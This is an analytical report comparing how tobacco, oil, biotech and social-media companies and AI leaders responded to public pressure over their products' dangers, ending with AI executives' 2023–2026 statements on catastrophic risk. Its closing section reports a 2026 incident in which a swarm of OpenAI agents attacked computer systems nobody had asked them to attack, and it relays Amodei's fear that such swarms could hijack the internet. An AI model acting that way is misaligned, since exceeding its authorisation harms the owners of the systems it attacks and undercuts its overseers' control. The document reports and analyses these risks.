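In May 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, made the oil industry's equivalent of Liggett's admission, though no lawsuit had forced him to. In his *Climate Change Speech* at Stanford University, he said that leading scientists now agreed on "a discernible human influence on the climate", and that it would be unwise and potentially dangerous to ignore the concern.

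Browne's speech passes all three tests of candour. He named the risk. He gave its size and uncertainty, with a forecast of 1 to 3.5°C of warming over a century and a warning that these were "wide margins of error". He also gave his company's share, saying that BP's own operations produced about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year and that the fuel it sold brought the total to about 95 million, or 1% of emissions from human activity. He argued that the time to act comes before certainty, when "the possibility cannot be discounted".

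Browne could be candid without selling less oil. He rejected sudden, drastic limits on emissions as "surely wrong" and expected demand to rise from almost 73 million barrels a day to over 85 million within ten years, which would be "very profitable" for efficient companies. Solar power would add to oil and gas rather than replace them. BP already had 10% of the world's solar market and wanted $1 billion in solar sales within a decade. The company was also helping to design a voluntary system for trading emissions, and Browne made clear he preferred such market schemes to regulation alone. A company that expects governments to act can gain by admitting the problem early and helping to write the rules.

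His peers disliked the speech anyway. "He's out of the church," one of them, who asked not to be named, told the Los Angeles Times (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*). In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, made the same accusation, and that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot". Some environmental groups accused BP of greenwash, even though he was agreeing with them. BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions, and the disapproval didn't stop other companies from leaving later.

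BP then set an emissions target and met it eight years early, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*. Environmental Defense was BP's partner in the effort and had an interest in its success. The target covered only BP's own operations, which by Browne's figures produced less than a tenth of the combined carbon from its operations and products.

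The search for new oil continued. DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for Action on Climate Change* (2015), from a site that campaigns against climate denial, argues that Browne never won over his own ranks. Peter Walters, another former head of BP, was helping oversee climate-sceptic publications at a think tank around the time of Browne's speech. Devex reports that BP put less emphasis on climate policy after Browne left. Grogan-Fenn's *ExxonMobil* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the activist investor group Follow This was considering suing BP for keeping a climate proposal off the ballot at its annual meeting. Browne's candour was partly a personal position, and it had less influence at BP after he left.

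### ExxonMobil and its shareholders

ExxonMobil has faced the more persistent pressure from investors. In 2017 its shareholders voted for a report on how climate policy could affect the business, and the company published one. Shareholders also approved requests for reports on lobbying in 2021 and for an analysis of future scenarios in 2022. Other investors put climate-minded directors on the board. Grogan-Fenn counts at least four shareholder proposals at every annual meeting from 2016 to 2024, with a peak of 13 in 2023.

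In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors, Follow This and the small American wealth manager Arjuna Capital, over a proposal that it cut emissions faster. Companies normally ask the SEC for permission to exclude a proposal, but ExxonMobil went to a federal court in Texas instead. Its complaint accused the two of buying shares only to submit proposals that would "diminish the company's existing business", according to Minerva Analytics' *Exxon lawsuit against shareholder activist voided* (2024).

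The investors withdrew the proposal and promised not to submit it again, but ExxonMobil kept suing. Posner reports in *Court calls a halt to Exxon case against Arjuna* that the judge dropped Follow This from the case because it was a Dutch association outside his jurisdiction. Arjuna then promised "unconditionally and irrevocably" never again to submit a proposal about climate change or greenhouse gases to ExxonMobil's shareholders. ExxonMobil said this wasn't enough. In June the judge dismissed the case because the two sides had nothing left to dispute.

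Trade groups supported the lawsuit, arguing that activists "inundate public corporations" with ideological proposals, as Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids* reports. The judge had some sympathy with them and mocked Arjuna for backing down so quickly. But he called ExxonMobil's remaining objections nitpicking, and said they lent some weight to Arjuna's suspicions about the company's motives. He wrote that Arjuna's promise was "great news" if ExxonMobil was worried about Arjuna, but "a gut-punch" if the company was using Arjuna to fight the SEC.

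The lawsuit was at least partly retaliation, because ExxonMobil continued it after the investors had withdrawn their proposal and there was nothing left to keep off the ballot. Follow This's founder called withdrawing the toughest decision in the group's history. The lawsuit also seems to have discouraged other investors. No shareholder proposals came to a vote at ExxonMobil in 2025, although investors may have had other reasons to hold back.

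ExxonMobil has since made such proposals harder to win. In September 2025 it launched a programme that lets small shareholders have their votes cast automatically for whatever the board recommends. More than 100,000 had joined by March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*). When New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds that own ExxonMobil shares, asked for other voting options, the company accused him of misleading investors. His office complained in *From Scorched Earth to Mars* (2026) that ExxonMobil had dismissed its criticism as "scaremongering" and "bullying". In May 2026 shareholders approved moving the company's legal home to Texas (Brewer, 2026, *Exxon Investors Approve Legal Move To Texas*). The state's governor has said its laws make it harder to sue board members.

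In October 2026 the SEC published a report on the campaign for climate-minded directors at ExxonMobil and warned investors that acting together to influence a company could bring them more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*. The warning gives large investors their own reason to stay quiet. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) places the report within a broader effort to curb investor activism on climate.

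Differences in what investors demanded may help explain why ExxonMobil published a report after one vote but sued over a later proposal. A report on climate risk costs a company little and can reassure investors, while faster emissions cuts would affect what it sells. ExxonMobil had also become more practised at resisting by 2024, so the difference in demands is only one possible explanation.

### What set Liggett and BP apart

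| Company | Position at the time | What it said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liggett, 1997 | Tiny, in debt, at risk of bankruptcy from lawsuits | Smoking kills and is addictive, and the industry markets to minors | Helped the states sue its rivals and went on selling cigarettes |
| Philip Morris, 1997 | Market leader, with the most to lose in court | Addictive "under some definitions" | Large settlement, then corrective statements on a judge's orders |
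| BP, 1997 | Large, with a stake in solar power and emissions trading | Warming is a serious risk, and BP's share is about 1% | Met an early target, but gave climate less emphasis after Browne left |
| Exxon, 1988 to the 2010s | Large, with accurate projections of its own | The science is too uncertain | Reports for shareholders, then a lawsuit against two of them |

Size can't explain both breaks, because Liggett was tiny and BP was one of the world's largest oil companies. Litigation explains Liggett's break much better than BP's. American cities, counties and states have filed dozens of climate lawsuits against oil companies, but mostly after reporters uncovered Exxon's documents in 2015, long after Browne's speech.

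Both companies did have unusually little to lose by making the admission. Liggett gained little from the industry's joint denial and could use the admission to settle the lawsuits. BP could accept the science without giving up oil, as long as governments moved gradually. But Exxon sold the same product and could have done the same, so having little to lose doesn't fully explain BP's decision either. Leadership probably mattered more at BP. Browne had been chief executive for only a couple of years and had fewer past denials of his own to defend, while Raymond kept disputing the science into the next decade. LeBow was even freer to change course, because he controlled his company and didn't need to persuade other large shareholders.

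Two companies are too few to test any of this, and people remember them because they broke ranks. It is more useful to compare Liggett in 1997 with Liggett a few years earlier. In 1993 and 1994 it already had a small market share, heavy debts and LeBow as its owner, yet its leaders were still denying under oath that smoking was addictive. The main change by 1997 was that many more states were suing and were willing to bargain, and that pressure made Liggett more candid.

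### Whether pressure caused the denial

Cigarette makers and Exxon both began their denial when bad news about a profitable product reached the public, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim that pressure makes companies defensive. Cigarette makers set up a committee to spread doubt within weeks of an alarming article in Life, before any smoker had sued. Exxon's strategy of emphasising uncertainty dates from the year the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his warming projections to Congress. The #ExxonKnew campaign, which accuses the company of deception, took off about 27 years later.

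Public attention still played a part, since a company has no need to deny a danger that nobody has heard of. As the economic models would predict, attention made denial worth paying for, and it could have done so without making any executives angry.

The effect of lawsuits depended largely on whether the tobacco companies could expect to win. While smokers sued one at a time and ran out of money, litigation encouraged denial, because the companies could win and admitting that smoking was addictive would have helped their opponents. Once state governments were suing with public money and internal documents, the companies could no longer count on winning. LeBow then found it cheaper to tell the truth, and Philip Morris became somewhat more candid. An observer in 1985 could reasonably have concluded that lawsuits made tobacco companies defensive, although by 1998 there was good evidence that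 they encouraged candor.

Bolstering may explain why the denials lasted so long, since a chief executive who has publicly rejected the science for years has a position to defend. The documents are better evidence of what companies knew than of what their leaders believed. The 1982 projections circulated widely among Exxon's managers, so Raymond almost certainly knew about the company's research, but he may have persuaded himself that it was wrong. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Massachusetts attorney general, who is suing ExxonMobil for deception, filed documents about the company's internal deliberations that nobody outside the case had seen.

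Retaliation looks more like a response to pressure than denial does. ExxonMobil sued Arjuna and Follow This over their shareholder proposal, the year after the number of proposals peaked. Cigarette makers spent heavily to wear down the smokers who sued them, and attacked LeBow within hours of his settlement. Outsiders can identify and date what caused these responses. But the responses were also useful to the companies, so they don't show that anyone acted out of anger.

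## Genetic engineering and social media: warnings from inside

Tobacco and oil executives denied dangers that, for the most part, other people had made public. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, signed a warning about their own technology in 2023 and now face pressure to say more. The biologists who invented gene splicing had a similar experience in the 1970s. Meta, called Facebook until late 2021, fits the comparison less well. It employed researchers to measure how its products harmed people, and an employee made their findings public.

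### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from two viruses. He then planned to put genes from one of them, a monkey virus called SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in laboratory animals. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reports that the plan shocked a few scientists who learned of it. Berg postponed the experiment.

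In April 1974 he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. They wrote an open letter, published in *Science* that July, asking scientists to suspend work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

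The letter was more candid than the 2023 statement on AI. Its signers named particular hazards, admitted that nobody knew how large they were, and gave up experiments of their own without waiting for their rivals to stop first.

About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met for the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued rules along these lines in 1976. Until then, scientists had raised the alarm, managed the pause and decided when to end it.

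Outsiders then joined the argument. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's proposed laboratory and stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel allowed the work with extra safeguards. Other cities had similar debates, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), and New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill. In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written by critics of the research, observed that the research was no longer a matter for "self regulation" by scientists, and that General Electric already held three patents. At a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977,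 protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and waved a banner quoting Hitler until a biologist ripped it apart.

The biologists fought the bills hard. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University and others lobbied New York's governor, who vetoed his state's bill in the summer of 1977 as a restriction on academic freedom. Kennedy put off his bill that September, and it later died in a House committee. Xconomy attributes its failure partly to animosity between two committee chairmen, so the scientists' opposition doesn't fully explain it.

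### Why they fought the laws

People who asked for a halt in 1974 and lobbied against legal limits in 1977 may have changed their position because they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, although the change looks like defensiveness under pressure. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories was very unlikely to become a germ that could spread among people. Later experiments were also reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules. In the nearly 50 years since then, gene splicing hasn't caused the epidemic that people worried about.

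The timing doesn't show whether the evidence or the political pressure made the biologists less worried, because the reassuring evidence arrived in the same months as the bills. The biologists turned out to be largely right, which counts in their favour. Still, people can reach a correct conclusion because it suits them, and researchers facing a federal commission had good reason to read the new results generously.

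Watson's change of mind doesn't fit either explanation well. At Asilomar, seven months after *Science* published the letter he had signed, he argued for dropping the moratorium, and he later said he regretted signing. He had changed his mind before the Cambridge hearings, the bills in Congress and the Falmouth meeting, so public pressure can't have been the original cause, though it may have made him more outspoken.

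The simplest explanation is that Berg's group had only ever asked scientists to restrain themselves. They hadn't asked for a commission with legal power over their laboratories, so they could oppose one without changing their minds about the risk. Reactance theory would also predict this. Similarly, an AI executive could talk about extinction for years and lobby against a bill to prevent it without changing his position.

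Berg himself became unsure whether he should have spoken out. In March 1977, the month of the protest at the National Academy, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him whether he had made the right decision. According to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, Berg answered that it was right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it over again. The experience had been unpleasant enough to explain his doubts. Hardy writes in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that many of the scientists involved saw the debate as one of the most anguished and bitter controversies in modern science.

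The doubts don't seem to have lasted. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) looked back on Asilomar, which Singer had helped to organise, as a "unique conference" that opened an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. In 2015 Berg joined other biologists in warning against heritable changes to human DNA, so the uproar of the 1970s hadn't stopped him from raising another alarm. But his field had flourished, Congress had passed no law against it, and he had won a Nobel Prize. A scientist whose warning had closed his own laboratory might remember the episode differently, and anyone who watched the Cambridge hearings and decided to keep a worry to himself would have left no record.

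### Modified crops and a company that had given no warning

In the 1990s companies began selling crops made with recombinant DNA, and Monsanto was among the leaders. It had never warned about its own product, so critics had no warning to quote against it.

European opposition to genetically modified crops rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The first shipments arrived around the time of the mad cow disease crisis, which had nothing to do with genetic modification but made people nervous about their food. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, dropped modified ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, several governments refused to approve any new modified crops, which halted approvals across the European Union.

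Monsanto first tried reassurance, spending $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998. In October 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to market sterile-seed technology, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. That week he conceded to a Greenpeace conference in London, by video link, that Monsanto had antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

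Monsanto's tone had gone from confident to contrite in about a year, so pressure doesn't always make a company more defensive. Shapiro's speech wasn't fully candid, though. He regretted the company's manner but still defended modified crops, and the seeds he gave up weren't yet on sale. He may also have had little to admit, because the scientific consensus is that the crops are safe. A company that keeps calling its product safe under public pressure isn't necessarily in denial, since it may be right.

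A researcher who studied the protests against genetically engineered crops in 2023 concluded that small groups could achieve a great deal. No march in the late 1990s drew tens of thousands of people, but activists got plenty of attention by occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. They also had allies in office, such as Green ministers, and national governments could ban a crop on their own, so campaigners didn't have to win everywhere at once. The supermarkets' decisions helped, but they reinforced a political trend that had already begun in 1997. Some activists destroyed crops to make experiments more expensive, and European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

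The researcher disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. The history is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. The lessons for AI are based on about ten more hours, and the researcher was less confident in them. One lesson was that campaigns aimed directly at AI companies probably wouldn't stop development, because the companies weren't building their models for short-term profit (OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022) and AI had too many uses to boycott. Such campaigns might still win particular safety policies. In 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and within months Google said it wouldn't renew the contract.

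In Europe, shops and governments changed what was sold, and Monsanto's own opinion of its crops mattered much less. The Google case differed because the critics were the company's own staff. Monsanto's critics had no allies inside the company to lose, so the objection that harsh tactics lose goodwill never applied to them.

### What Zuckerberg learned from the leak

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram, Meta's photo-sharing app, made them feel worse about their bodies. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who went on to testify to Congress. (Several people have since resigned from AI companies and spoken publicly about safety.)

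The next day, Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that recent events had made him "consider whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues", according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. In *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, Hughes and Swift (2026) say he asked whether Meta should stop studying harm to its users' mental health.

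Zuckerberg had noticed that Apple avoided the problem. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026). He also thought Meta drew more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the material seem more common on its platforms. When Apple did try to act against such material, critics attacked it, and 9to5Mac reports that he thought this might encourage Apple to go back to doing little.

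Zuckerberg's reasoning in the email is very close to that in Lyon and Maxwell's model, where a company with failures to hide is better off without a system for finding them. He was writing privately to colleagues, so the email is better evidence of how he saw the incentives than a press statement would be. An AI company that publishes an alarming safety test result has the same problem, because critics can quote it but have no such result to quote against a rival that ran no test. Zuckerberg only raises the question of cutting back research, though, so other evidence is needed to show whether Meta did so.

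### What researchers say happened next

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted its internal research. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) says that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta gave researchers in sensitive areas a lawyer who had to approve their plans, data and reports. It says the company also ruled out certain topics and questions, softened or deleted findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed.

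In one of his examples, a survey of virtual reality headset users, 44% reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know.

Savage (2025), who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, says in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She doubts she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. The finding that had embarrassed Meta in 2021 was about body image.

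Meta rejected these allegations. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said they relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since early 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In written answers to the subcommittee, Sattizahn (2025) replied that the whistleblowers had never claimed a blanket ban on research. The approvals do not rule out the whistleblowers' account, because a company can approve 180 studies and still keep the most damaging questions out of them.

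Six current and former researchers gave sworn declarations, so the claims are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But much of the detail concerns virtual reality, and a federal judge was wary of generalising from it. In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, presiding over the states' trial against Meta, said Sattizahn could testify only about specific instances of interference because he hadn't been at the company very long or held a senior post. She also found that one Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed legal privilege over dealings with a researcher, and suggested that the lawyer "go take an ethics course" (MLex, 2026).

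Meta may have been dropping unwelcome research before Haugen's disclosures. According to a court filing described in Cumhuriyet's *Meta, gençlere verdiği zararı yıllar önce tespit etmiş*, a Meta study called Project Mercury found in about 2020 that people who gave up social media for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing the company allege that Meta ended the study because it disliked the results. Meta says the methods were flawed. If the districts are right, exposure made an existing practice worse.

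Lawsuits were another reason to restrict research. New Mexico and a large group of other states sued Meta in 2023. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own studies and messages, so each new study could become evidence against the company. Savage says the legal scrutiny of her work grew more severe between 2022 and 2023. Meta may have been preparing for court, or it may still have been reacting to Haugen.

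### A public defence that hardly changed

After the leak, Zuckerberg kept arguing in public, mostly bolstering his own position but also criticising his critics. In October 2021 he said that accusing Meta of ignoring hard problems to make money made "a good soundbite", and that American polarisation had started rising before he was born, according to Fortune (2021). He also said people had used the leaked research to construct a false narrative.

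Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Meta for eight years, testified in August 2026 that Zuckerberg had not told the truth in 2021 when he denied putting profits over safety. Meta's lawyer answered that the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and hadn't deceived anyone about them (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). In March, a New Mexico jury had already found that Meta made false or misleading statements and hid what it knew about harm to children (AP, *As New Mexico jury finds Meta platforms harm children*, 2026).

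Meta responded to that verdict by saying it remained confident in "our record of protecting teens online". It expressed the same confidence the next day, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case described in KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). It did so again in August, when a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Repeated confrontation seems to have given Meta a standard answer, since its wording did not visibly change after three defeats in five months.

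### Safer products, with less research behind them

Meta did change its products under outside pressure, according to Savage, a critic of the company. She says that educating parents became a priority at Instagram only after Haugen's disclosures. In virtual reality, Meta had done nothing about parental supervision for eight years until, under pressure from regulators, its leaders demanded supervision tools in less than a year. Savage considers the tools rushed and inadequate, and by her account Meta was tightening its control over her research at the same time.

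Meta may have added safety features while cutting back on internal research because a company can show a feature to regulators or advertise it to parents, while an internal study of harm mostly helps its critics. Pressure would therefore have made features more valuable to Meta and research more dangerous. But features built without research may not work, and a company that has stopped doing the research can't easily tell. An internal document cited at the Los Angeles trial showed that only 1.1% of teenage users used Meta's optional daily time limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*.

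The larger changes came through the courts. On 26 August 2026, eight days after the states' trial began, Meta agreed to settle. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocked between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). These settings are on by default, so they should reach far more teenagers than the old time limit did. The judge has since approved the deal (News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026)).

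Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. It will pay about $12 billion over ten years, or roughly 2% of its 2025 profit each year. If its competitors accept similar terms, it will pay about $5 billion more and the daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer said the plan's success depended on other platforms following, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). AI campaigners similarly want company leaders to promise to pause if their competitors do the same. But Meta made its promise in a legal settlement that also imposed substantial limits regardless of what its rivals did.

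The settlement may also weaken the advantage of not knowing. It bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and gives an independent auditor access to its staff, raw data and internal documents, so Meta will find it harder to say that it never looked. However, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, as saying that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents are therefore unlikely to see what the auditor finds.

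## What AI leaders have said in public, 2023 to 2026

Meta gave much the same answer after each of its court defeats, but the heads of the leading AI companies have varied more in what they say about catastrophic risk. In 2023 several of them warned of extinction. By 2025 Altman sounded calmer, and by the end of 2026 he and Amodei were both calling for limits on their own industry. We need to know who changed and when before crediting or blaming campaigners for these shifts.

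### Who sounded calmer by 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, regularly grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) assessed eight companies, partly on how openly they and their leaders discussed extreme risks. For this part, the institute collected quotations and wrote a short judgement of each company.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and its leaders regularly raised extreme risks without prompting, and OpenAI and its leaders sometimes did. Hassabis and his colleagues at Google DeepMind often discussed them in interviews, but Google's top executives didn't. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". xAI as a company shared nothing on the subject, although Musk had been raising it since 2014. Meta's leaders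 rarely addressed it and strongly disagreed with those who did.

The institute describes only one of the five main leaders, Altman, as softening his warnings. In 2015 he said that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to license AI developers and require outside audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He also predicted that year, in a post called "The Gentle Singularity", that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

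Altman's softer tone was a form of withdrawal, but the timing doesn't suggest that protesters caused it. He had also reversed his position on licensing, which the protesters hadn't asked him to do. By then President Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on AI, so an executive who still wanted licences would have been asking a government that didn't want to issue them. Counter-pressure from Washington explains the change better than protest does, though Altman may simply have become more optimistic.

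The change was also incomplete. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It added that research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

| Leader | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Urged licences and audits | Called required government approval "disastrous" | Backed slower progress, then proposed limits on superintelligence |
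| Amodei | Told senators AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years | Warned of threats to millions of lives | Called for slower progress, then for a legal power to halt development |
| Hassabis | Compared AI risk to climate change and warned against a similar delay | Called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" | Backed Amodei's call for slower progress |
| Musk | Put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20% | Said AI, not humans, would eventually be in charge | "Dario is right" |
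| Zuckerberg | Called deception by AI a "longer-term theoretical" risk | No new statement in the institute's record | Complained that his rivals talked too much about doom |

Amodei and Hassabis kept warning about catastrophic risk through 2025, although campaigners opposed their companies too. This suggests that pressure doesn't generally make AI leaders quieter.

Silence from the Chinese companies in the index can be misleading. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, not to speak to the media without approval. Without knowing this, an observer might think DeepSeek's chief executive was avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. The head of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

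The institute organised that statement, so it isn't a neutral judge. Because it also chose which quotations to include and didn't count how often each leader spoke, its record can show a marked change in tone but not a gradual one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lowered Anthropic's grade for information sharing from A- to B+, OpenAI's from B to B- and xAI's from C to D, but raised Google DeepMind's from C to B- and Meta's from D- to D+. These grades combine ten indicators, most of which have little to do with what executives say in interviews. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect later events. It also warned that the leaders of some companies, including xAI, sounded more reassuring than their commercial conduct and lobbying justified.

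### What the largest companies acknowledge

Few business executives talk about extinction. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any risk from AI.

The researchers studied the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages where a company acknowledged any of 24 risks. People then checked the results for every company. The researchers also emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 replied.

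Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. A random sample of 100 represents the other 900, so each company in it counts for nine. An estimated 62% of all 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. That estimate implies that about 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged none, since 32 plus nine times 65 is 617.

A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Even by this standard, only two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems might act against human goals, which is behind most fears of losing control of AI. Both were among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, a group that includes Google's parent company, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of those 13 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people. None of the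 100 acknowledged that a race between developers could lead them to release unsafe systems.

Saeri and colleagues also compared the results with the opinions of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered most severe.

The study excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers chose their sample. It relied on company documents, most of them published before March 2026, so Hassabis could warn about AI in a television interview without affecting Google's result. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

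The study covers only one period, so it can't show whether pressure changed what companies acknowledged. But most of the companies acknowledged nothing, even though campaigners had presumably never approached most of them about AI. Silence about AI risk is therefore normal for a large company and isn't by itself a sign that critics have made it defensive.

### The warnings of 2026

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

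In the same essay, Amodei also criticised some of the people who shared his concern about AI risk. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him included thinking about the risk "in a quasi-religious way" as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He wrote that some people who had raised the alarm earlier used off-putting language and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* called "doomerism" a slur and accused Amodei of attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

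On 12 September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons:

1. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.
2. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

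Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same attitude could do catastrophic harm. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

The essay meets all three conditions for candour. Amodei also said that slowing down doesn't mean halting. The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that a company's employees have, and he committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, and Musk replied that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

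On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, and it would let the government halt development, according to The Business Times. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

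Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The two statements are consistent only if he thinks people may well make the wrong choices, and in that case readers need to know which wrong choices worry him most.

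Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They wrote that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it shared human values perfectly. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and said OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over the future. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

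For Altman this was a big change from "The Gentle Singularity", but it was less candid than Amodei's September essay. He and Brockman gave no estimate of the chance of losing control. They also disclosed selectively, mentioning that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but not that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

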